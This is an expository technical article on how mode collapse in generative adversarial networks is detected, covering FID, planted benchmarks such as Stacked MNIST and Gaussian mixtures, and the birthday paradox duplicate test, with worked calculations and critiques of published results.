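# Detecting mode collapse in generative adversarial networks: what each test needs to know

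## What mode collapse is and why it is hard to see

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method that produces new examples resembling a given set, most often of photographs. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. The discriminator is trained to tell the two sources apart, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. Mode collapse means that the trained generator produces less variety than its training data had. For example, a GAN trained on photographs of cats and dogs may produce excellent images of cats but none of dogs.

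### Samples without probabilities

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and wrote the contest as a single formula. With $z$ for the random numbers, $G(z)$ for the image the generator makes from them and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's output on an image $x$, it reads

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random } z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

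The first term is an average over real images and is highest when $D$ gives them values near 1. The second is an average over generated images and is highest when $D$ gives them values near 0. The discriminator's parameters move to raise $V$, the generator's to lower it. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of the generator's images. With that discriminator in place, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. So on paper the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution with nothing missing. The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function whatever and reaches its optimum at every step. Real training alternates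 small adjustments to two networks of limited size, and the guarantee does not carry over.

A GAN's generator can produce any number of samples from $p_g$, but it cannot compute the probability of a particular image. Many other generative models can, so they can be checked by averaging the log-probability they assign to real images held out of training. A model that had left out dogs would do badly on the held-out dogs. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, explain why this check fails for a GAN. The generator maps each $z$ to exactly one image, so a generator with 10 random inputs covers only a ten-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of 28-by-28-pixel images. The probability density is infinite on that surface and zero everywhere else, and a held-out image almost never lies exactly on it. Wu and colleagues got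 around this by adding Gaussian noise to every output and estimating the likelihood of the noisy model with a long sampling procedure. The result depends on how much noise is added, and the procedure requires the generator itself, not just a folder of its samples.

### What counts as a mode

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a probability distribution. Nobody can plot the peaks of a distribution over photographs, so researchers use "mode" for something they can count: the components of an artificial mixture they built, classes such as the digit 7, types of object such as people or fountains, or clusters that an algorithm found. A test can therefore detect gaps only in whichever of these units it counts.

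Wu and colleagues tested GANs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A hundred samples from one GAN contained 37 ones and a single 2, so the generator was badly skewed across classes but did make 2s. Its log-likelihood was also 364 nats (units of natural logarithm) below that of a variational autoencoder, another type of generative model. The skew could not explain this gap, because getting a digit's frequency wrong by a factor of ten lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. They then searched for settings of $z$ that would reproduce individual digits, and the GANs failed on some, including digits from the training set. The generators seem to have missed whole ways of writing a digit, which a count by class would not have detected. The 2.3-nat limit also means that log-likelihood barely changes when a generator produces a mode ten times too rarely.

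If a training set is half cat photographs and half dog photographs, we can count each species as a mode. A generator that makes only cats has a missing mode, and one that makes 95 cats for every 5 dogs has an under-represented mode. A third generator might make cats and dogs in equal numbers, but with every dog the same golden retriever in the same pose, which is within-mode collapse. Sorting the outputs into cats and dogs reveals the problem in the first two generators but not in the third. If we count each breed as a mode instead, that same third generator has missing modes.

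### The Helvetica scenario

Goodfellow and colleagues warned of mode collapse in the 2014 paper that introduced GANs. They called it "the Helvetica scenario" and wrote that a generator trained for too long without an update to the discriminator "collapses too many values of z to the same value of x". Barnett (2018) proved the reasoning behind this warning, which earlier work had stated without proof, in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*. Only the second term of the objective $V$ depends on the generator, and for each $z$ that term is lowest when $G(z)$ is an image to which $D$ gives its highest value. If the discriminator is fixed, the generator can therefore do no better than to output that one image for every $z$.

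In practice the discriminator keeps training. Once every output is the same picture, it only has to learn to reject that picture. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2016) reproduces a toy example in which the data form several separate clusters of points. The generator makes one cluster at a time and moves to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject the current one. Goodfellow reports that complete collapse is rare on real images but partial collapse is common, with many outputs sharing a colour scheme or a texture, or showing the same dog from different angles. This is probably because partial collapse is much harder for a discriminator to detect, since each view of the dog is a plausible photograph on its own.

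Researchers disagree about why generators drop modes. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gui, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points to the most common generator loss function, which penalizes implausible images heavily and omissions hardly at all, so repeating safe images gives the lowest loss. Goodfellow had already argued against this type of explanation. GANs also settle on few modes when trained on a loss that penalizes omissions more than implausible images, and generators often drop more modes than their loss encourages. This evidence suggests that the training procedure is responsible, and it means that we cannot tell from the choice of loss whether a particular GAN has collapsed.

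### Three checks that miss it

The training losses are the easiest thing to check, but they may not reveal mode collapse, because the generator's loss on an image depends only on the discriminator's output for that image, not on the rest of the batch. Sixty-four copies of one convincing cat give the same loss as sixty-four different cats that the discriminator rates equally. With an ideal discriminator, $V$ would reveal the collapse. If the data were half cats and half dogs, and the generator made perfect cats but no dogs, $D^*$ would be 1/3 on every cat and 1 on every dog, and $V$ would be −0.95 instead of the −1.39 of a perfect generator. Real discriminators are not ideal, and a generator with few distinct outputs can provably fool a discriminator of limited size. Each network's loss also depends on the other network, so a falling generator loss may mean only that the discriminator has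 got worse.

Most papers print a grid of samples. Wu and colleagues compared grids from three GANs with log-likelihoods of about 329, 544 and 626 nats, and found it difficult to see any difference. A grid can also miss a rare mode by chance. If a mode holds 1% of the data, even a perfect generator will leave it out of a grid of 64 images 53% of the time ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$), so its absence is very weak evidence that the generator has dropped it. A grid of several thousand images would be enough to tell, provided someone looked through them all and knew what to look for. No grid is big enough to check finer kinds of variety, because, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, a person can inspect only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

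The third habit is to print each generated image next to the most similar training image, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014 to show that their model had not memorized its training set. This comparison can't reveal missing modes because it starts from the generated images. If a generator trained on cats and dogs makes only cats, the search finds training cats and never a dog. The comparison is also a weak test of memorization. Theis and colleagues cropped small photographs, moved the crop by two pixels in each direction, and found that this could change which training image was nearest by pixel distance. A model that stored slightly shifted copies of its training images would therefore pass the test.

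### Feature extractors and the Fréchet Inception Distance

Shifting an image by two pixels can distort a distance computed from pixels, so researchers usually compare images with a feature extractor instead. This is a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector, in the hope that images with similar content get vectors that are close together. The usual choice has been Inception, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that people had labelled by category. Researchers feed it an image, discard the predicted category and use the activations of a late layer as the vector.

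Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, built on this the score that became standard, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID. An older measure, the Inception Score, used the same network but never compared generated images with real ones. To compute FID, one passes a sample of real images and a sample of generated images through Inception, takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set of vectors, and measures how far apart two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances would be:

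$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_x - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_x + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_x \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript $x$ stands for real and $g$ for generated, and a lower score is better. Heusel and colleagues checked that the score rises steadily as they damage images with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or stray pixels, or mix ImageNet pictures into a set of faces. None of those six tests reduces the variety of the data.

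FID can rise when modes are missing, but other faults can raise it by the same amount. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_x - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_x - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real data are half cats and half dogs, and the feature is −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog. The real data then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that makes only dogs has mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so it scores 2. Another generator makes both animals equally often, but adds an artefact that shifts every image by 1.41 along the feature. It has mean 1.41 and standard deviation 1, so it also scores about 2. A generator that alternates between one fixed cat and one fixed dog scores 0, because the feature only distinguishes cats from dogs.

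The same confusion occurs in real networks. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows two GANs trained on MNIST with similar FIDs. The one that scores 32 draws realistic digits but omits some of the ten, while the one that scores 29 draws poor digits that appear to cover all ten. Which fault affects FID more also depends on the dataset. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID follows realism more closely when the real images are all faces, and variety more closely on mixed collections such as ImageNet.

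Very low FID scores no longer mean much. *FeaTok* (2026) reports that ImageNet's validation photographs score 1.68 against its training photographs. Some current generators score lower, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. A newer score depends less on Inception because it averages the distance over six feature extractors. But it is still a single number, so it cannot show where in the feature space the two sets of images differ. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) makes this criticism of the proposed replacements for FID in general.

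Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested whether a GAN could reproduce particular pictures, which an excellent FID may not reveal. They took StyleGAN-XL, which has an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet, and searched for the $z$ that would best reproduce each picture. For pictures the GAN had made, the search recovered almost exact copies. For training photographs, the error was about ten times as large, and a photograph of a bird came back as a realistic but different bird. The search's success on generated pictures makes it hard to attribute these failures to a weak search. Whether they count as mode collapse depends on how the term is defined, because the generator can certainly make birds, and a generator that makes varied birds may still be unable to make a particular one.

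### What a test may require

All tests for mode collapse need generated samples or the generator itself. Samples alone don't show what should be among them, and the tests differ in where they get that information. There are six things a test may require.

- Human inspection: people look at generated samples while the test is under way, for instance to decide whether two faces are the same face.
- Human labels, meaning categories that people assigned to data beforehand. They usually enter a test through a classifier that learned from them.
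- Known mode structure, which is a list of the modes, and often of their proportions, that exists before the test begins.
- A pretrained network, to extract features or to recognize classes and objects. This can hide another requirement: FID needs no labels for the images under test, but Inception learned its features from the labels of ImageNet.
- A reference sample, the real data with which one compares the generated samples. A mode that is absent from the reference sample cannot show up as a gap.
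- Access to the model or its training run. The noisy likelihoods of Wu and colleagues and the searches of Friedman and Weiss both need the generator's weights, and other methods need the discriminator or a record of training, which the developers of a GAN may never have released.

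## Gaussian mixtures and stacked digits: counting modes known in advance

Anyone who builds a dataset from scratch knows exactly which modes it has. They can train a GAN on it, draw samples from the generator and count how many modes appear. Researchers have mostly done this with three datasets: eight clusters of points on a ring, 25 clusters on a grid, and images that each combine three handwritten digits.

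### The planted datasets

The ring and the grid contain points in a plane instead of images. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) uses a ring of eight Gaussian clouds, equally spaced around a circle of radius 2. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.02, so neighbouring centres are about 77 standard deviations apart. The grid in *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) has five rows of five clouds, with centres 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.05. In both datasets, the clouds are equally common and the space between them is practically empty, so the modes are clearly separated.

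A plot of the generated points shows the result at a glance. The toy example in Goodfellow's tutorial, where the generator moves from one cluster to the next, comes from Metz and colleagues' plots of the ring.

Each image in the third dataset, Stacked MNIST, uses three randomly chosen MNIST digits as its red, green and blue channels. Each of the 1,000 possible digit triples counts as one mode, so an image with a 3 in red, a 0 in green and a 7 in blue belongs to mode 307. Lin and colleagues trained on 128,000 images, or about 128 per triple. The triples are not quite equally common, because MNIST has more ones than fives, but researchers treat them as if they were.

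### Counting rules

For the ring and the grid, later papers adopted a rule from *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017). The rule is to draw 2,500 points from the generator and call a point "high quality" if it lies within three standard deviations of the nearest centre. A mode counts as captured if at least one high-quality point lies nearest to its centre.

They also report the percentage of high-quality points. In two dimensions, the ideal value is $1 - e^{-9/2} \approx 98.9\%$, the share of a Gaussian's points that lie within three standard deviations of its mean. Lin and colleagues measured the same figure on the real data. In the ring experiment of Srivastava and colleagues, a plain GAN scored 99.3%, slightly higher than the real data, while producing only one of the eight modes.

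The count can also overstate coverage. Khorramshahi, Souri and colleagues (2020), in *GANs with Variational Entropy Regularizers*, object that a single stray point is enough for a mode to count. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) requires at least $0.01 \cdot N/M$ samples near a centre, where $N$ is the number of samples and $M$ the number of modes. With 25 modes, that threshold is one point for 2,500 samples, the same as before, but 40 points for 100,000 samples.

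The digits in Stacked MNIST have no centre to measure from, since people write the same digit in many ways. Researchers instead run a digit classifier on each colour channel of a generated image. The three predicted digits form a triple, and researchers count the triples that occur at least once across the generated images.

A count says nothing about how often each mode occurs, so most papers add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $q_i$ is the share of generated samples in mode $i$ and $p_i$ is the known share in the data, it is

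$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares match. With 1,000 equally common modes, a generator that makes $k$ of them equally often and the rest never scores $\log(1000/k)$. We can therefore convert any score into an equivalent number of equally common modes, $1000\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. Srivastava and colleagues' own method, VEEGAN, found 150 triples with a divergence of 2.95, which is equivalent to only 52. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) includes a more extreme case in its comparison, an adversarial score-matching model that found all 1,000 triples but had a divergence of 1.49, which is equivalent to 225.

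### How many samples are enough

A mode can be missing from a set of samples by chance, as in the earlier example of 64 images. If a generator produces a mode with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ samples contain none of it is $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$.

A sample of 2,500 is ample for the grid, where a perfect generator would put about 100 points in each cloud, but it is too small for Stacked MNIST. Each triple has a probability of 1/1,000, so a sample of that size from a perfect generator would miss any given triple with probability $e^{-2.5} \approx 0.082$, and the generator would appear to have dropped about 82 of the 1,000. Srivastava and colleagues and Lin and colleagues used 26,000 samples, which reduces the expected number of triples missed by chance to $1000\,e^{-26}$, or about five billionths.

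A 95% chance of seeing one particular triple requires about 3,000 draws, and a 95% chance of seeing all of them requires about 9,900. As a rule of thumb, seeing a mode with share $p$ takes $3/p$ draws, so a mode that makes up one image in 100,000 takes 300,000.

Under-represented modes are harder to notice. If a generator makes one triple ten times too rarely, a set of 26,000 samples will still include it 93% of the time, and the mode count will be perfect. The divergence will not show the problem either. Chance alone gives a perfect generator a divergence of about 0.019 at this sample size, varying by about 0.0009 from one set of samples to the next, and losing a triple altogether adds only 0.001. The number of samples of each triple would reveal the problem, because a perfect generator would make about 26 of each and almost never fewer than four. However, these papers give only the two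 summary numbers as their main results.

### Same names, different networks

Metz and colleagues introduced unrolling, which trains the generator against a prediction of how the discriminator will respond over its next few updates. They wanted to show on Stacked MNIST that this reduces mode collapse, but networks of ordinary size already produced all 1,000 triples without it. This contradicted an earlier report by Che and colleagues that GANs drop modes on such data. *AdaGAN* (2017) also found that simple GANs could generate all 1,000 triples.

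Metz and colleagues therefore made the networks smaller until modes went missing. Their ordinary discriminator had convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 256 filters. For this test, they used discriminators with 4, 8 and 16 filters ("half size") or 2, 4 and 8 ("quarter size"). In 25,600 samples, the plain GAN produced 628 distinct triples at half size and 31 at quarter size. Ten steps of unrolling raised these counts to 817 and 327.

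The VEEGAN and PacGAN papers later compared their methods with unrolling on Stacked MNIST. VEEGAN adds a network that maps images back to the random numbers they were generated from, and PacGAN uses a discriminator that classifies several samples together. The table gives the average number of triples found in each experiment.

| Experiment | Discriminator | Plain GAN | Unrolled GAN | New method |
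|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | Quarter size | 31 | 327 | – |
| Metz and colleagues | Half size | 628 | 817 | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Standard | 99 | 49 | VEEGAN: 150 |
| Lin and colleagues | Standard | 79 | – | PacGAN: 1,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | Quarter size | 79 | – | PacGAN: 485–667 |
| Lin and colleagues | Half size | 488 | – | PacGAN: 820–867 |

Unrolling finds 817 triples or 49, depending on the experiment, and PacGAN finds 485 or 1,000. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative. PacGAN beats the plain GAN in all three of its set-ups. However, when the PacGAN paper repeated the small-network experiments, it trained five times as long as Metz and colleagues had.

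Discriminator size does not explain all of these differences. Lin and colleagues' standard discriminator had 4.3 million parameters, their half-size one roughly 2,000, and their quarter-size one fewer than 750. Yet the plain GAN found far more triples with the half-size discriminator than with the standard one. The two set-ups also differed in the generator and the training schedule, so we cannot say which change was responsible.

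The mode count also varies by chance. The plain GAN's 628 has a standard error of 141, so the true average could easily be 500 or 750. For this reason, *$(\alpha_D,\alpha_G)$-GANs* (2023) trains each configuration from 100 random starting points. It reports that the average number of modes also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Someone with a list of the modes can use the count to pick good settings, but the paper notes that this is difficult without one.

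The simpler datasets have the same problem. On the ring, a plain GAN captured 1 of 8 modes in experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, 6.3 on average in those by Lin and colleagues, and all 8 in those by Khorramshahi and colleagues. On the grid, it captured 3.3, 17.3 and 19 of 25 modes, respectively. Srivastava and colleagues note in a footnote that a plain GAN can recover all 25 with some settings.

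Later papers often copy such figures into their tables. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma* lists VEEGAN at 762 triples, five times the number in VEEGAN's own paper. It lists PacGAN at 992, although PacGAN produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs with the standard set-up of its own paper. A reader who sees only the table can't tell whether a new method is better or just used a better network.

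### A modern GAN on the old benchmark

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) still used Stacked MNIST in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* to develop R3GAN, a simplified modern GAN whose discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one rather than on its own. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a small network with the ordinary loss and then with the relative one, keeping all other settings fixed. The network produced 693 triples with the ordinary loss and all 1,000 with the relative one, and the divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.08. This is the best use of a planted benchmark, because only one thing changed and the correct answer is known. However, they give no error bars, and the results of Metz and colleagues suggest that a single run can differ noticeably from the average.

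The final R3GAN, with about 20.7 million parameters in each of its two networks, produced all 1,000 triples with a divergence of 0.029, the lowest of the eleven models compared. If the evaluation used the usual 26,000 samples, a perfect generator would have scored about 0.019, which leaves little room for improvement. Five of the other models also produced every triple. The benchmark is therefore still useful for detecting bad training methods, but no longer for ranking good ones.

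### Variety inside a mode

Counting modes does not measure variety within them. A generator that produced only the 25 grid centres, each equally often, would capture every mode, have 100% high-quality points and match the known frequencies. On Stacked MNIST, a generator could store one drawing of each digit and combine the ten drawings at random. It would get a perfect score with only 1,000 distinct images, although MNIST contains 70,000 drawings. Wu and colleagues found that some GANs miss whole ways of writing a digit, which this test would not detect.

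In *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, Lin, Huang and Liu (2026) show that trained GANs can map many different values of $z$ to nearly the same output, which they call many-to-one collapse. Their remedy, pairing, trains an extra network to identify which $z$ produced each output. This is only possible if the outputs differ, so the generator learns to keep them distinct.

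They first trained small GANs on a mixture of several Gaussian clouds. With a common stabilizing technique, which penalizes the discriminator when its output changes steeply around real data, the generator reached every cloud but bunched its points tightly within each one. Coverage, the share of real points with a generated point in their immediate neighbourhood, was only 0.28. With pairing instead of the penalty, the generator missed one cloud but spread its points better in the others, and coverage was 0.48. A count of modes would rank the first generator higher despite its lower coverage. With both techniques, coverage rose to 0.86.

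Another experiment used a continuous ring with no separate clouds, so there were no modes to miss. With the penalty alone, the points bunched on short arcs and coverage was 0.37. Recall, a related score in which nearness depends on the spacing of the generated points, was 0.95 and did not reveal the bunching. Pairing raised coverage to 0.85. Lin, Huang and Liu also tried R3GAN's loss on their artificial data, and the points still bunched. This does not mean that the full R3GAN has the same fault, because their networks had only two hidden layers of 128 units.

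Their evidence from photographs is weaker. When they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships, pairing raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.73 while recall stayed at 0.42. But when they also randomly altered the training images, a standard way to stabilize GANs, coverage was 0.780 without pairing and 0.784 with it. They argue that the alterations hide many-to-one collapse without curing it. We can't judge from the scores alone whether they are right.

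Experimenters can also add known variation within a mode. Metz and colleagues gave each MNIST digit a single random colour from a known distribution, and compared the colours in the generated images with those in the training data. At all three network sizes they tried, five steps of unrolling brought the colours closer to the correct distribution, while a single step moved them further from it. The lack of variety was almost impossible to see by eye. The test covers only the added variation, so it would not detect a generator that drew every 7 the same way in the right range of colours.

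### What full marks say about photographs

The ring and the grid need no human judgement, labels or pretrained network. They require only known modes, which experimenters have because they constructed the data. However, to test a GAN already trained on faces, they must train a new one on the artificial data by the same method and hope that the result carries over.

The Stacked MNIST test needs a digit classifier trained on human-labelled MNIST digits, and the classifier's mistakes can hide a missing mode. If it misclassified 1% of digits at random, it would assign about 770 of 26,000 images to the wrong triple. If the generator left out one triple but made all the others, that triple would still receive 0.8 images on average, and would appear to be present more than half the time. The classifier also assigns a digit to every image, even a smudge. Mangalam and Garg (2021), in *Overcoming Mode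 Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, give the ambiguity of generated samples as one reason to study mode collapse on artificial data instead.

Planted modes are also unusually easy to learn because they are few, equally common and far apart. Stacked MNIST has 1,000 of them, but a generator only has to learn ten digits and combine them freely. To measure this, Mangalam and Garg built planted datasets at five levels of difficulty. They start with Gaussian clouds in a plane and pass the points through increasingly complicated functions, some of which produce points with as many dimensions as an MNIST image. The functions are reversible, so they can map generated points back to the plane and see which clouds are missing. They placed ordinary MNIST between the first and second levels in difficulty. All four existing types of GAN they tested coped with MNIST but lost more than a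 quarter of the modes at the fifth level.

The counting rule can also fail in higher dimensions. Srivastava and colleagues tested GANs on ten Gaussians with 700 dimensions each, and counted a point as high quality if it was within 10 standard deviations of a centre. But in 700 dimensions, a typical point lies about $\sqrt{700} \approx 26$ standard deviations from the centre of its own Gaussian. If they used Euclidean distance, almost none of the real data would have passed. VEEGAN's 28% of high-quality points would then be a sign that its samples were bunched too close to the centres.

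Photographs of faces or scenes have no agreed list of modes. *Inclusive GAN* (2020) gives this as its reason for starting with Stacked MNIST before moving on to real images. Classes are a poor substitute for such a list. Srivastava and colleagues chose not to count classes as modes on CIFAR-10 because each class is so varied that a generator could produce all ten and still miss most of the variation within them.

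Results on Stacked MNIST can differ widely from results on photographs. R3GAN finds all 1,000 triples, but its recall on faces is only 0.49. StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN, found 940 triples and has a recall of 0.43 on the same faces. The benchmark can also exaggerate the harm from a change in training. When Huang and colleagues applied their discriminator penalties only once every eight training steps to save computation, FID became slightly worse on faces and CIFAR-10, but training failed completely on Stacked MNIST and the 25-cloud grid.

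## The birthday paradox test: people look for duplicates

A generator with too little variety will repeat itself, and the birthday paradox test relies on people to spot the repeated images, which they can do without a list of modes. The test grew out of a theoretical result that a generator can do almost perfectly in training while producing only a limited number of distinct images.

### How stored images can fool a discriminator

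Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered a generator that stores $m$ real images and outputs one of them at random. They proved that against a discriminator with $n$ parameters, such a generator can bring the training objective within $\varepsilon$ of its optimum with only

$$m = O\left(\frac{n \log n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

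images. The support size, meaning the number of distinct outputs, can therefore be finite and grow almost in proportion to the discriminator, even if the real distribution has infinitely many images.

The proof starts with a single fixed discriminator. The objective depends only on averages of the discriminator's outputs. Its average over $m$ randomly chosen images will be close to its average over all real images, just as a poll of a thousand voters comes close to the result for the whole electorate. The probability that the two averages differ by more than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as $m\varepsilon^2$ grows.

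However, training searches for the discriminator that best separates the two sources, so the stored images must match the real ones for every discriminator at once. There are infinitely many discriminators, but a tiny change in a discriminator's parameters barely changes its output, so a finite list can represent them all. The length of this list is roughly exponential in $n \log n$. Once $m\varepsilon^2$ exceeds $n \log n$ by a constant factor, a random choice of images is very unlikely to give a large error for even one discriminator on the list.

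An ideal discriminator would detect this generator by outputting 0 on the stored images and 1 on everything else, which would make the objective $V$ equal 0 instead of −1.39. A real discriminator is limited by its number of parameters, so more training data would not help it do the same. The stored images need not come from the training set, so a search for copied training images might find nothing.

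The theorem does not show that actual GANs have this problem. If we set the unknown constants to 1, a discriminator with a million parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives about 1.4 billion images, far more than any GAN of the time was trained on. The theorem also proves only that such a generator exists, not that training would find it.

Some GANs train an additional network, an encoder, to map images back to random numbers. The discriminator then judges each image together with its random numbers. Researchers hoped this would reduce mode collapse, but Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, proved that it need not. Their proof assumes that a few scattered pixels in every real image are pure noise. The encoder can copy out those pixels as the image's random numbers, and the generator can take a stored image and write the random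 numbers it was given into the same pixels. Either way, the discriminator receives a realistic image with matching noise, and the generator needs only slightly more stored images than before.

Later theoretical results differ on how general the problem is. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, 2018) showed that a GAN can in principle learn the full distribution from a reasonable number of samples if its discriminators are good at telling apart the distributions its generator can produce. But *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that even a generator at the true optimum of the game may not have learned the distribution. Neither result can be used to determine whether a particular trained GAN has collapsed.

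### The procedure

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) uses the birthday paradox to test experimentally how varied a GAN's images are. Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images for repeats, and an automatic measure of similarity can give the wrong result when pose or lighting changes slightly. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about one half, although there are 365 possible dates. Duplicates in a small sample can therefore reveal that variety is limited, even when the number of distinct images is much larger than the sample.

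The test has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ images from the generator.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Have a person look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples to find out how often a sample of size $M$ contains a duplicate.

If samples of $M$ images often contain duplicates, Arora and Zhang suspect that the generator has a support size of about $M^2$. A GAN's outputs vary continuously, so exact copies are unlikely, and a person looks for near-duplicates instead. A sample of 400 images contains 79,800 pairs, too many to check by eye, so an automatic measure picks out the most similar pairs and the person checks those to rule out false positives.

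The person also compares images with each other, whereas an ordinary discriminator scores one image at a time. Arora and colleagues suggest that human vision may resemble a network of moderate size. If so, a generator that has not learned the distribution could produce images that look realistic to us for the same reason that they fool a discriminator. Looking at them one by one would then be no better a safeguard than the discriminator.

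### From duplicates to a number

Suppose that a generator has $N$ distinct images and makes them equally often. The second image in a sample differs from the first with probability $1 - 1/N$, the third differs from both with probability $1 - 2/N$, and so on. The probability that $M$ images are all different is therefore

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{M-1}{N}\right) \approx e^{-M^2/2N}$$

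as long as $M$ is much smaller than $N$.

Arora and Zhang extend this to a generator that makes the $N$ images only a share $\rho$ of the time and other images otherwise. Each of the $N$ images now has probability $\rho/N$ on average, so they replace $1 - i/N$ with $1 - i\rho/N$ in the product. An uneven spread would only make duplicates more common. They conclude that the probability of at least one duplicate is at least

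$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{M^2\rho}{2N}\right)$$

The published formula is slightly wrong because it treats all the earlier images as members of the set, when only a share $\rho$ of them are. The exponent should contain $\rho^2$ instead of $\rho$. For example, if a generator draws from a set of 1,000 images half of the time and never repeats itself otherwise, the formula gives a probability of at least 20% for a duplicate among 30 images, but the true value is about 10%. The error is harmless when $\rho$ is close to 1.

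Arora and Zhang found duplicates in about half of all samples of 400 faces from one GAN. Their rule gives a support size of $400^2 = 160{,}000$. If the images are equally likely, we can calculate the number exactly by setting $e^{-M^2/2N}$ to one half, which gives

$$N = \frac{M^2}{2\ln 2} = \frac{160{,}000}{1.386} \approx 115{,}000$$

With 160,000 equally likely images, only 39% of samples would contain a duplicate. The rule is meant as a rough guide, so this difference matters less than the uncertainty in the measured rate of one half. Arora and Zhang do not report how many samples they inspected. If duplicates appeared in 10 samples out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for $N$ would run from about 60,000 to 250,000. For the same GAN, they also found duplicates in 90% of samples of 640 images, which corresponds to an $N$ of about 89,000 and agrees fairly well with the first measurement.

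### Why duplicates do not measure support size

Real generators do not make all their images equally often. If $P(x)$ is the probability of image $x$, two independent draws are the same image with probability $\sum_x P(x)^2$. A sample of $M$ images has about $M^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of duplicate pairs is $\frac{M^2}{2}\sum_x P(x)^2$. What the test estimates is therefore the inverse collision probability

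$$\beta = \frac{1}{\sum_x P(x)^2}$$

$\beta$ equals the support size when all images are equally likely and is smaller otherwise. If one image has a probability of 10%, $\beta$ cannot exceed 100, however many other images there are.

Arora and Zhang discuss this example, in which a generator produces one image 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% of its output over an enormous number of images. A sample of 20 images would probably contain a duplicate. They argue that producing one image so often is itself a failure. This is reasonable, but it is a different failure from having few distinct images and may need a different remedy. A developer could filter out one over-produced image, but could not add variety that the generator lacks.

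They also offer a theorem to show that frequent duplicates do imply a small set of images. In the July 2017 version of the paper, they first calculate an upper limit on $\beta$, written $\beta_{\max}$ here, from $M$ and the probability that a sample of that size contains a duplicate. They then state that for any $\rho$ close to 1, some set holding at least a share $\rho$ of the probability has a size of at most

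$$\frac{\rho^2}{1/\beta_{\max} - (1-\rho)^2}$$

A simple example contradicts this. Suppose a generator makes one image 3% of the time and spreads the other 97% evenly over a billion images. Almost all duplicates will be copies of the common image, and $\beta$ is about $1/0.03^2 \approx 1{,}100$. A sample of 56 images contains a duplicate with probability 0.504, which gives a $\beta_{\max}$ of about 2,255. For $\rho = 0.98$, the formula implies that some set of at most about 22,000 images accounts for 98% of the generator's output. But the common image accounts for only 3 of those 98 percentage points, so the set must also contain about 979 million other images.

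The proof wrongly assumes that all images in the set are equally likely. For a set of a given size, duplicates are rarest when the probabilities are equal. The calculation therefore gives a lower bound on the set's size, but the theorem requires an upper bound.

Support size is never smaller than $\beta$, so a generator that rarely produces duplicates must have many distinct images. But frequent duplicates can occur whether the support is small or large. They show only that the generator makes at least one image too often, because the most common image must have a probability of at least $1/\beta$. This is still evidence against the GAN if the real distribution has no image that probable.

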